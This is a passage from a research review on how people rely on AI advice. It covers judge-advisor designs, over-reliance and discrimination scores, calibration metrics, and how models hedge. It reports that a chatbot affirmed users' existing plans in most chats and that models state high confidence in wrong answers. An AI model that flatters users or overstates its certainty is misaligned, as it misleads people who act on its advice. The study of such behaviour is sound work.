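### The judge-advisor procedure

Behavioural measures avoid some of these problems by observing a decision. The standard design is the judge-advisor procedure, which psychologists developed to study how people take advice from one another. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone. The researcher then shows the judge an advisor's answer, and the judge answers again. The judge can keep the first answer, adopt the advisor's or, if the answer is a number, choose a value in between. Many researchers pay participants according to the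 accuracy of the final answer, so that careless answers earn less.

When the judge chooses between options, the usual measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the judge changes to the advisor's answer. Suppose a user answers 100 questions and the chatbot disagrees with her on 40 of them. If she then changes 14 of those answers to match the chatbot's, her switch rate is 14/40, or 35%. The calculation leaves out the 60 agreements because her behaviour would look the same whether she trusted the chatbot or ignored it.

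For numerical answers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a man plans to put £200 into a fund, a chatbot suggests £600, and he invests £360. The weight of advice is (360 − 200) / (600 − 200) = 0.4, meaning he moved 40% of the way towards the suggestion. The weight would be 0 if he had ignored the suggestion and 1 if he had adopted it in full.

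The formula has no value when the advice equals the first answer, and it can exaggerate small changes when the two are close. If the man had planned to invest £590 and ended up at £620, his weight of advice would be 3, though he moved only £30. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.4 could come from a group in which everybody moved 40% of the way or from one in which four people in ten adopted the advice completely and six ignored it. A designer worried about blind acceptance would want to know which pattern produced the average.

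Neither measure shows whether following the advice was a good idea. If the best amount to invest was £300, the man's move from £200 to £360 cut his error from £100 to £60, but adopting the advice in full would have raised it to £300. A researcher needs a task with a known answer to judge whether advice helped. In *谁更听信AI?*, a Chinese study of who listens to AI advice, participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice from a human or an AI, and guessed again. The person has a true weight, so a researcher using that design could score accuracy as well as the weight of advice.

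Asking participants for a first answer also gives them an opinion to defend. Holland and colleagues suspected that answering first had changed how their participants saw the advice in relation to their own performance. People tend to defer more when they have not yet formed a view, and most chatbot users have not, so switch rates from the laboratory may understate how much they rely on a chatbot. Researchers can avoid this problem by skipping the first answer and comparing advised participants with a separate group who receive no advice, but then they cannot tell which participants changed their minds.

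### Checking behaviour and chat logs

Users may check a chatbot's advice before acting on it. The company can log a click on a cited source, but it will miss a call to the pharmacist or a search on another device. Researchers can learn about some of these checks by asking users. In the exit survey for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants read that they would get full credit whatever they said, then reported whether they had consulted external sources such as a web search. That assurance should make people more honest. But a single yes or no for a whole experiment cannot show whether they checked the doubtful answers or just a few at random, and only checking the doubtful ones would help them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

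Chat logs contain much more detail. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues asked people to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, while a control group received no advice. The researchers had a language model code 294 conversations for features such as factual questions and stated opinions. A research assistant independently coded a tenth of them, and the team dropped five features on which the assistant and the model agreed too little.

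In the logs, people asked the AI more factual questions than they asked a human advisor, and more often asked it outright for advice. The AI affirmed what the user was already planning in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors. But even in this controlled experiment, none of the coded advisor behaviours, such as sharing facts or justifying a recommendation, reliably predicted how far people moved from the donation they first intended. Researchers who have only transcripts from everyday use, which don't record the decision, should therefore be careful about inferring reliance from a comment like "thanks, that helps".

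The logs are more informative when linked to later behaviour. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) linked investors' questions and an assistant's answers to the investors' trading records on an American wealth management platform. Adopting the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points and reduced the expected return lost to poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points. This is good evidence that the assistant improved how people invested real money. But the average, like the net gains in the clinical studies, may hide cases where investors followed bad answers.

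### When attitudes and behaviour diverge

People's attitudes to AI only loosely match how much they use it, even when they report that use themselves. In *GAAIS-J*, which validated a Japanese version of a scale of attitudes to AI, positive attitudes correlated at 0.62 with trust in AI but at only 0.31 with how often people used generative AI each week. The gap between attitudes and behaviour is wider in experiments that observe people's decisions.

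Kappes and colleagues (2026) at City St George's, University of London, ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced them just as much. Scepticism about AI does not protect people from its influence, as the news agency pressetext put it in the headline of its report, *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*.

Earlier experiments by the same group support a more qualified conclusion. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a poster co-authored by Kappes, reports two experiments with 138 and 578 people. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI advisor) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one). They then played an investment game for money over 32 or 26 rounds, investing once before and once after receiving advice in each round. In the smaller experiment, the average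 preference was 57 and the average weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between AI and human advice. The larger experiment replicated these results.

An average of 57 is only just on the human side of indifference, so a large difference in behaviour would have been surprising. People with strong preferences did take more from the advisor they preferred, as Musso (2024) confirms for the two experiments together in a conference abstract of the same title. The pressetext headline therefore fits people with a mild dislike of AI advice better than it fits committed sceptics. Musso also found that people's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisors did. This suggests that questionnaires predict behaviour better when the questions are about the behaviour itself.

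Other research is divided on whether people give AI and human advice equal weight. The two studies in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* found that people treated AI and human advice similarly as evidence about the right answer. But the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". The result from the investment game may not extend to every kind of advice.

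Maier and colleagues found a gap in the other direction, with high trust in the AI but no visible effect on behaviour. Participants rated the AI advisor's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisor's at 4.35, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The trust items covered honesty, competence, loyalty and whether the advisor consistently gave its best answer. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance.

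The experiment cannot show that trust had no effect on reliance. When advisors named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. People who closely followed either advisor would have donated almost the same amount, so the average donation can't show which advisor people followed more. A donation also has no correct amount, so even if the AI had doubled donations, nobody could say whether people had trusted it too much.

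Influence is much easier to see when a choice has a right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of right choices rose by more than 20 percentage points, and when it promoted the worse one, the share fell by almost 30. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisors paid to promote a fund were less effective than the chatbot, unlike the human advisors in Musso's game. One possible reason is that Greubel's chatbot could argue its case in conversation, where fluent writing has more chance to persuade.

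Holland and colleagues tested whether trust and reliance change together as an aid gets better or worse. In each of 300 trials, participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, when the true ratio was 51 to 49. They then saw the aid's answer and could change their own. For one group the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of trials, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. The analysis covered 80 people.

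Trust stayed flat in both groups. The switch rate rose as the aid improved and fell as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability more clearly. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues with a similar design, trust declined in both groups while performance followed reliability.

Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. The switch rate could also have changed without participants noticing anything about the aid. Suppose a participant's first answers are right 70% of the time. A perfect aid disagrees with her only on the 30 trials in 100 that she got wrong. An aid that is right half of the time, with errors unrelated to hers, disagrees with her on about 50 trials, and she was right on 35 of those. If she is even slightly less sure of her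 answers on the images she got wrong, she will switch more often when the perfect aid disagrees with her, even if her opinion of the two aids is the same.

Holland and colleagues favour a different reading, in which people could not judge their own performance and followed the aid whether or not their first answer had been right. Their switch rate cannot test this reading because it combines right and wrong advice. Separate rates for each would help. If people switched equally often to right and wrong advice from the same aid, they were not telling the two apart, and the change over time would have to come from people becoming more or less willing to follow the aid in general.

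### What a study of calibration needs to measure

A study of calibration therefore needs questions with known answers and advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as in the planted-error experiments. In a live conversation, the researcher also has to record the advice each participant received. Testing the model beforehand is no substitute, because it may give different advice in conversation. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the AI, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested little more than a third of that.

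To measure reliance, a study needs participants' final decisions, separated by whether the advice was right or wrong, and either each participant's answer before seeing the advice or a comparison group that gets no advice. Researchers can use these data to calculate scores for over-reliance and discrimination. A log of which answers participants checked helps to explain the scores, since a user may reject a wrong answer because she looked it up or because she rejects most advice.

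A questionnaire should measure trust in the same units as accuracy so that the two can be compared. In the exit survey for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants estimated how often the advisor had said incorrect things. This was the right thing to ask about, but answers on a seven-point scale are hard to compare with a true error rate. Asking "How many of these ten answers do you think were right?" would allow a direct comparison. Asking participants how likely each answer is to be right, before revealing the truth, can also show whether their trust drops when the advice is wrong.

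## Scoring whether trust matches accuracy

Researchers use several scores to summarize how users in a study responded to right and wrong advice. A change to an assistant sometimes improves one score but not another.

### Error rates and first answers

The simplest scores count two kinds of mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, calculate both from the questions on which the user's first answer differs from the assistant's:

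over-reliance rate = switches to wrong advice / disagreements where the advice is wrong

under-reliance rate = refusals to switch to right advice / disagreements where the advice is right

Studies do not always report both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this subject. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate and eight reported an under-reliance rate, though some of the others used equivalent scores.

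Ten of the 22 took what the review calls the traditional view, which looks at the final answer and ignores what the user thought at first. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected that this lumps together people whom the AI misled and people who would have made the same mistake alone. They proposed two scores that depend on the first answer:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / questions where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

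relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / questions where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. If a question has only two options and the user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is then 1 minus the under-reliance rate, and relative self-reliance is 1 minus the over-reliance rate.

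Either of these scores can be misleading without the other. In Schemmer's experiment, 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction. Their relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was 30%, so they also kept their first answer 70% of the time when the advice was right. The 72% therefore reflected a reluctance to change answers more than an ability to recognise wrong advice. Their accuracy was 54% with the advice and 56% without it. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced each prediction, distinguished right from wrong advice somewhat better, following 39% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong advice.

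The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples accepted more correct advice than those who saw no examples, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers. This suggests they were more willing to follow the AI, rather than better at judging when to follow it.

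Studies differ in how they calculate relative self-reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used five-option questions from an American law-school admission test, so a participant and the chatbot could disagree and both be wrong. If the participant then kept her own wrong answer, Bo and colleagues counted it as correct self-reliance, whereas Schemmer's formula leaves such cases out. The choice matters because participants got only 36% of the questions right on their own.

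When answers are numerical, researchers also have to decide how far someone must move their estimate towards the advice before it counts as reliance. Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants relied on the advice in 80% of trials if any movement towards it counted, 61% if they had to move more than halfway, and 33% if they had to move almost all the way.

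### Willingness to follow and the ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory separates a user's general willingness to follow advice from her ability to tell right advice from wrong. It assumes that each piece of advice gives her an impression of its quality. Right advice seems better on average, but some wrong advice seems better than some right advice. She follows advice that seems good enough to meet a threshold, called the criterion. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies the theory to doctors deciding which patients to refer for suspected cancer. A doctor who raises the criterion makes fewer needless referrals but also misses more patients who need one.

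*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same model for advice from an AI. Let H be the share of right advice that the user accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 for a user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it rises as the gap between the two rates grows. The criterion, c, is negative for a user who leans towards accepting advice and positive for one who leans towards rejecting it.

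Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 two-option questions. The assistant is right on 70, so the user's first answer is right on the other 30. The table shows what might happen if the assistant never hedges, puts the same "I may be wrong" above every answer, or hedges mainly when it is wrong.

| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Final answers right | d′ | c |
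|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 56 | 21 | 65 | 0.32 | −0.68 |
| Hedge on every answer | 42 | 15 | 57 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Hedges mainly on wrong answers | 54 | 9 | 75 | 1.27 | −0.11 |

Hedging every answer cuts over-reliance from 70% to 50%, but the user now gets 57 questions right instead of 65. She rejects 20 more answers than before, 14 of them right and 6 wrong. This is the same 70:30 mix as the advice as a whole, so the hedge doesn't help her identify which answers to doubt. Most of the change is in the criterion, and the small fall in d′ amounts to fewer than two questions.

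When the assistant hedges mainly on wrong answers, the criterion is almost the same as with the blanket hedge, but d′ is five times as high. Over-reliance falls to 30%, and the user stops following only two of the right answers she used to follow. She is also the only one of the three users to get more than 70 answers right, the score a user would get by always following the assistant. Lower over-reliance therefore doesn't prove better calibration, because a designer can produce it just by making people more suspicious.

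Something similar happened with real people in Bo's experiment. When the chatbot's answers to the law-school questions had uncertain words highlighted, participants followed less of the harmful advice (38% instead of 56%) but also less of the helpful advice (52% instead of 66%), though the second drop could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues summarise such results by dividing the rate for helpful advice by the rate for harmful advice, so a ratio of 1 means people don't distinguish the two. But the ratio can rise merely because people follow less advice. In the worked example, the blanket hedge raises it from 1.14 to 1.20 even though the user gets eight fewer questions right.

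A score can also improve because people follow advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the increase in following did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell them apart.

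Trust seems to largely affect the criterion, meaning how readily users accept advice. Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to rate their trust in a simulated diagnostic assistant after every case. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Signal detection scores are unreliable when a participant sees few wrong answers. If she follows none of them, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite, so the formula breaks down. A common repair, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes, adds half a case to each count:

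corrected rate = (answers followed + 0.5) / (answers shown + 1)

The repair can make a user seem to tell right answers from wrong ones when she doesn't. A user who always followed the assistant in the worked example would have corrected rates of 70.5/71 and 30.5/31. These give a d′ of 0.31, nearly the same as that of the user who saw no hedges, only because she saw more right answers than wrong ones. *Interacting with fallible AI* handles unequal numbers of right and wrong answers by estimating all participants' scores together in a Bayesian model that accounts for the uncertainty in each score.

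### What each problem costs the user

Two users can have the same d′ but lose very different amounts if only one of them follows advice at roughly the right rate. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad separately from the loss from following advice at the wrong rate. They had noticed that the usual definitions of reliance lead to a contradiction. People with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet in the same experiments most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as following it too much.

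Their framework compares the user with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the question, the user's first answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the one with the better expected result. It needs four scores. The benchmark, R, is what the rational decision-maker would achieve. The baseline, R₀, is the better of two simple policies: always following the AI, or never following it. B is the user's actual score. The last one, Rm, is the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the user does. From these,

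reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R₀)

If the rational decision-maker in the worked example can recognise every wrong answer, R is 100. R₀ is 70, the result of always following. Without hedges, the user switched on 77 questions. Someone who switched just as often but chose the best cases would follow all 70 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and get 93 right. The user got 65 right. Of her 35 mistakes, 7 therefore come from switching too often and 28 from switching on the wrong questions. Dividing each by 30, the difference between R and R₀, gives a reliance loss of 0.23 and a discrimination loss of 0.93.

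With a hedge on every answer, she switches on 57 questions, which is too few. Her rate of following causes 13 mistakes (the reliance loss), and poor discrimination causes 30. With hedges mainly on wrong answers, the reliance loss is 7 and poor discrimination causes 18 mistakes. The reliance loss was also 7 without hedges, so the improvement of ten questions over having no hedges comes entirely from better discrimination.

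This can change what researchers conclude from an experiment. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They found no detectable difference in overall performance and suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust the AI less would have addressed only a small part of it.

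A second reanalysis used data from Fogliato and colleagues, who had asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. People either saw the AI's recommendation from the start or made their own prediction first, as in the judge-advisor procedure. When they answered first, they followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Answering first may therefore make people defer less without helping them choose when to defer.

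Guo's benchmark depends on what a perfectly rational person could have known. In their main analyses, Guo and colleagues let the rational decision-maker learn from the same cases they scored it on, which gave it some hindsight and exaggerates the possible gain. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the calculations with a more conservative method. Schemmer and colleagues make a related point about errors that follow no pattern. If nothing in the worked example distinguished the assistant's 30 wrong answers from its 70 right ones, no rational person could get more than 70 right, and the best policy would be to follow the assistant every time.

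Judging a decision by its outcome can also be unfair. If someone follows an advisor who has been right 99 times in 100, and the advice is wrong this time, most of these scores count that person as over-reliant. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) with the distinction between grading reliance by outcome and grading it by strategy, which means judging whether following the advice was the better bet at the time.

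### Scoring stated confidence

Researchers can also ask users how likely each answer is to be right, which avoids the need for a disagreement. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, scored such estimates in two ways. For calibration they used the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the estimates into bands, such as 60 to 80%, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

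ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

For discrimination they used the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Ties usually count as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

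A user can have a perfect score on either measure and a poor one on the other. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. A user who says "80%" every time has an ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, because she knows how often the assistant is right but not which answers to doubt. Another user says "60%" for every right answer and "40%" for every wrong one. Her AUC is a perfect 1, but her ECE is 0.4 because every rating is off by 40 percentage points. The second user's ratings are more useful for judging whether a particular answer is right.

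Steyvers and colleagues also calculated both scores for the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users did not see. The calibration gap is the users' ECE minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the users'. A large gap means that the model's probabilities contain information about its errors that is missing from its wording. In their experiments, the users' AUC was about 0.6, and the models' was 0.75 to 0.78.

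The worked example seems realistic. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The user who saw no hedges, with a d′ of 0.32, would have an AUC of 0.59, and the user who saw hedges mainly on wrong answers would have an AUC of about 0.82. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models' own confidence typically reaches an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. Well-aimed hedges could therefore produce an improvement this large only if users picked up nearly all the information in the model's confidence.

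*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if it has better discrimination, meaning that its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Limits of the scores

In most experiments, the researcher chooses the AI's error rate. Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that an AI with 86% accuracy was right only half the time, Bo and colleagues gave good and bad advice equally often, and Srinivasan and Thomason simulated assistants that were right 71% or 64% of the time. A design that helps at these error rates may not help at realistic ones. If the assistant in the worked example were right in 95 disagreements out of 100, and users followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would get 77.5 questions right with no hedges and 76.8 with hedges mainly on wrong answers.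 With so few wrong answers, users would lose more by rejecting hedged answers that were right than they would gain by rejecting those that were wrong.

Scores based on disagreements leave out the questions on which the user and the assistant agree. This is a serious omission for chatbots, which often confirm what people already have in mind, as the one in Maier's donation experiment did. If the woman with the headache already thinks ibuprofen is safe and the chatbot confirms it, she may take the tablet with more confidence and less checking, but neither of Schemmer's scores would reflect this.

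*Beyond AI advice* estimates H and F for people who gave no first answer by comparing their decisions with those of a control group that received no advice. The researcher divides the change in the average decision by the largest change the advice could have caused. If 40% of the control group and 70% of the group given correct advice choose the right option, the advice raised the share by 30 points out of a possible 60, so H is 0.5. The same calculation for wrong advice gives F.

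Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. A rational user should follow advice only if the probability that it is right exceeds

cost of following wrong advice / (cost of following wrong advice + cost of rejecting right advice)

If a dangerous bleed is 19 times as bad as an evening with an untreated headache, the woman should want to be at least 95% sure the tablet is safe before she takes it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly treats over-reliance as setting the required confidence too low for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as setting it too high.

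Hedging every answer can help after all if one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If the user in the worked example loses 5 points for following wrong advice and 1 for rejecting right advice, she loses 119 points without hedges and 103 with a hedge on every answer. Making her more suspicious reduces her loss whenever following wrong advice is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. But she would lose only 70 points if she ignored the assistant altogether. The only version of the assistant worth consulting is the one that hedges mainly on wrong answers, which reduces her loss to 61. A study should therefore report both error rates, so that readers can weight them for their own case.

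Participants in experiments rarely face such consequences. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study in which wrong decisions had no consequences, suggests that participants may therefore have agreed with the AI more readily than people would at work. Most scores also allow only following or rejecting advice, although checking it is often the sensible response. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), which tested language models instead of people, defines calibrated reliance as choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, and counts checking as an option. By that definition, even very reliable advice can be worth checking if an error would be severe, and a check is wasted if its result could not change the decision.

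None of these scores works without a right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. Researchers can still score the factual claims within such advice. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave his job, for example, they can test whether he accepts true claims about his notice period or pension more readily than false ones.

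## What happens when the assistant expresses uncertainty

In the worked example above, hedging helped the user tell right advice from wrong only when the assistant hedged mainly on its wrong answers. This kind of hedging depends on four linked steps, and researchers have found weaknesses in all of them.

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the headache, "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen is probably fine with warfarin." For this to help her, the model's internal confidence must be lower for this false answer than for true ones, and the wording must convey that. She must also read "I'm not sure" as real doubt about the answer, though she could easily mistake it for politeness. She must then act on that doubt, perhaps by not taking the tablet until she can ask a pharmacist.

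Early experiments were fairly encouraging. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions along with answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that the phrasing mattered, since an impersonal hedge such as "there is an uncertainty, but" reduced reliance less. One possible reason is that impersonal wording sounds like a remark about medical knowledge in general, whereas "I'm not sure" clearly refers to the answer.

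In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more realistic and better separated right answers from wrong ones. So readers can use a hedge that reflects the model's confidence. But the researchers matched the wording to the model's probabilities themselves, which a chatbot in ordinary use has to do on its own. Participants also only had to give an estimate, not act on it.

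### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Most tests of models cover the first two links together, by asking for an answer and a number. In one such test, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random and always gave a probability of 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human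 volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score of 0.103 means it usually gave higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. But the benchmark makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart than everyday use does. A quarter of its questions were unknowable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and a model can recognise those from the question alone.

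Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit by the company Toryx, tested models on reading charts and on harder questions about a folder of financial documents. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used far harder problems, asking ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and to state the chance for each.

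| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right or settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents | about 98% | about 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Charts | 97.8% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts only because they were easy. It stated the same confidence on the financial questions, where it got nearly one in five wrong. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, was underconfident on the charts.

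The result for the conjectures probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because choosing the problems a model rates most highly tends to pick out the ones it has overrated. The model was also forecasting its own success, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. Still, its estimates were poor even as a ranking. Their Brier score was 0.351, and an estimate of 61.7% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.357, so the individual estimates contained almost no information about which conjectures the model would settle.

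OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to these models, but newer models are not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on *ConfidenceBench* than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Within a generation, the larger models scored better, which matters for anyone whose free chatbot runs on a small one.

### From internal confidence to words

The discrimination gap in Steyvers's experiments showed that a model can contain information about its own errors that never reaches the user. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a possible cause, which Miao and Ungar found by examining models' internal activity. One pattern of activity tracks whether the answer is likely to be right, and another tracks the confidence that the model will state. The two are geometrically orthogonal, so one can change without the other changing. If that holds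 generally, a model can state high confidence in an answer even when its internal signals indicate that the answer is doubtful.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that asking for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. So most users see only the hedges that a model includes unprompted, and these can be rare. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which journalists asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

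Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how much information such hedges contain. They collected thousands of hedged sentences written by models, paid people to rate how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They then applied the program to models' answers to short factual questions. They measured discrimination with the AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance.

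With no special instructions, GPT-5's wording scored 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 4's scored 0.62. An instruction to hedge when unsure raised Claude's score to 0.82 but GPT-5's only to 0.53. When the researchers asked for numbers instead, GPT-5 scored 0.72 and Claude 0.49. Both models evidently had some information about their own errors, but Claude conveyed it better in words and GPT-5 in numbers. A designer therefore needs to test the particular model before choosing between words and percentages.

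Telling models to hedge improved discrimination for every model tested on those questions. Part of the gain may have come from models declining to answer, because the AUC counted a refusal as zero confidence. Discrimination also improved after Tao and colleagues trained a small open model on sentences whose hedging matched its uncertainty. The AUC of the model's ordinary wording on another set of questions rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

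### How readers interpret words and numbers

Even a well-chosen hedge can mean different things to different readers. Research that Ulmer and colleagues review found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. They also take it to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse, so "possible" deafness sounds more probable than "possible" insomnia. If that applies to drug advice, the woman would think a bleed was more likely than an upset stomach when told that each was "possible", even if the model assigned both the same probability.

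Tao and colleagues treat the average rating of a sentence as its meaning, which limits what their scores can show. They acknowledge that one person might reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% confidence and another as 70%. The same hedge would then lead one user to reject the answer and the other to accept it.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But the interviewees disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Because there were only eight interviewees,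 all under 30, the interviews show the range of interpretations but not how common each is.

These readings would lead to different behaviour. Users who think "85% confident" means a 15% chance of error have a reason to check an important answer, while those who think it means the chatbot has already checked have a reason not to. Even a perfectly calibrated number would mislead the second group.

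Labels such as "high" and "low" avoid false precision, but they don't show where one category ends and the next begins. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, note that 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and as medium in another. A chatbot could explain what its labels or numbers mean, as several of Warren's interviewees wanted.

### Whether labels improve decisions

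In the largest experiment on these displays, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one question to a chatbot and its reply. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the reply was either right or wrong. The wrong medical reply gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw only the question and reply. Others also saw source icons, or one of four displays of high or low confidence: a small label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the reply combined with source icons.

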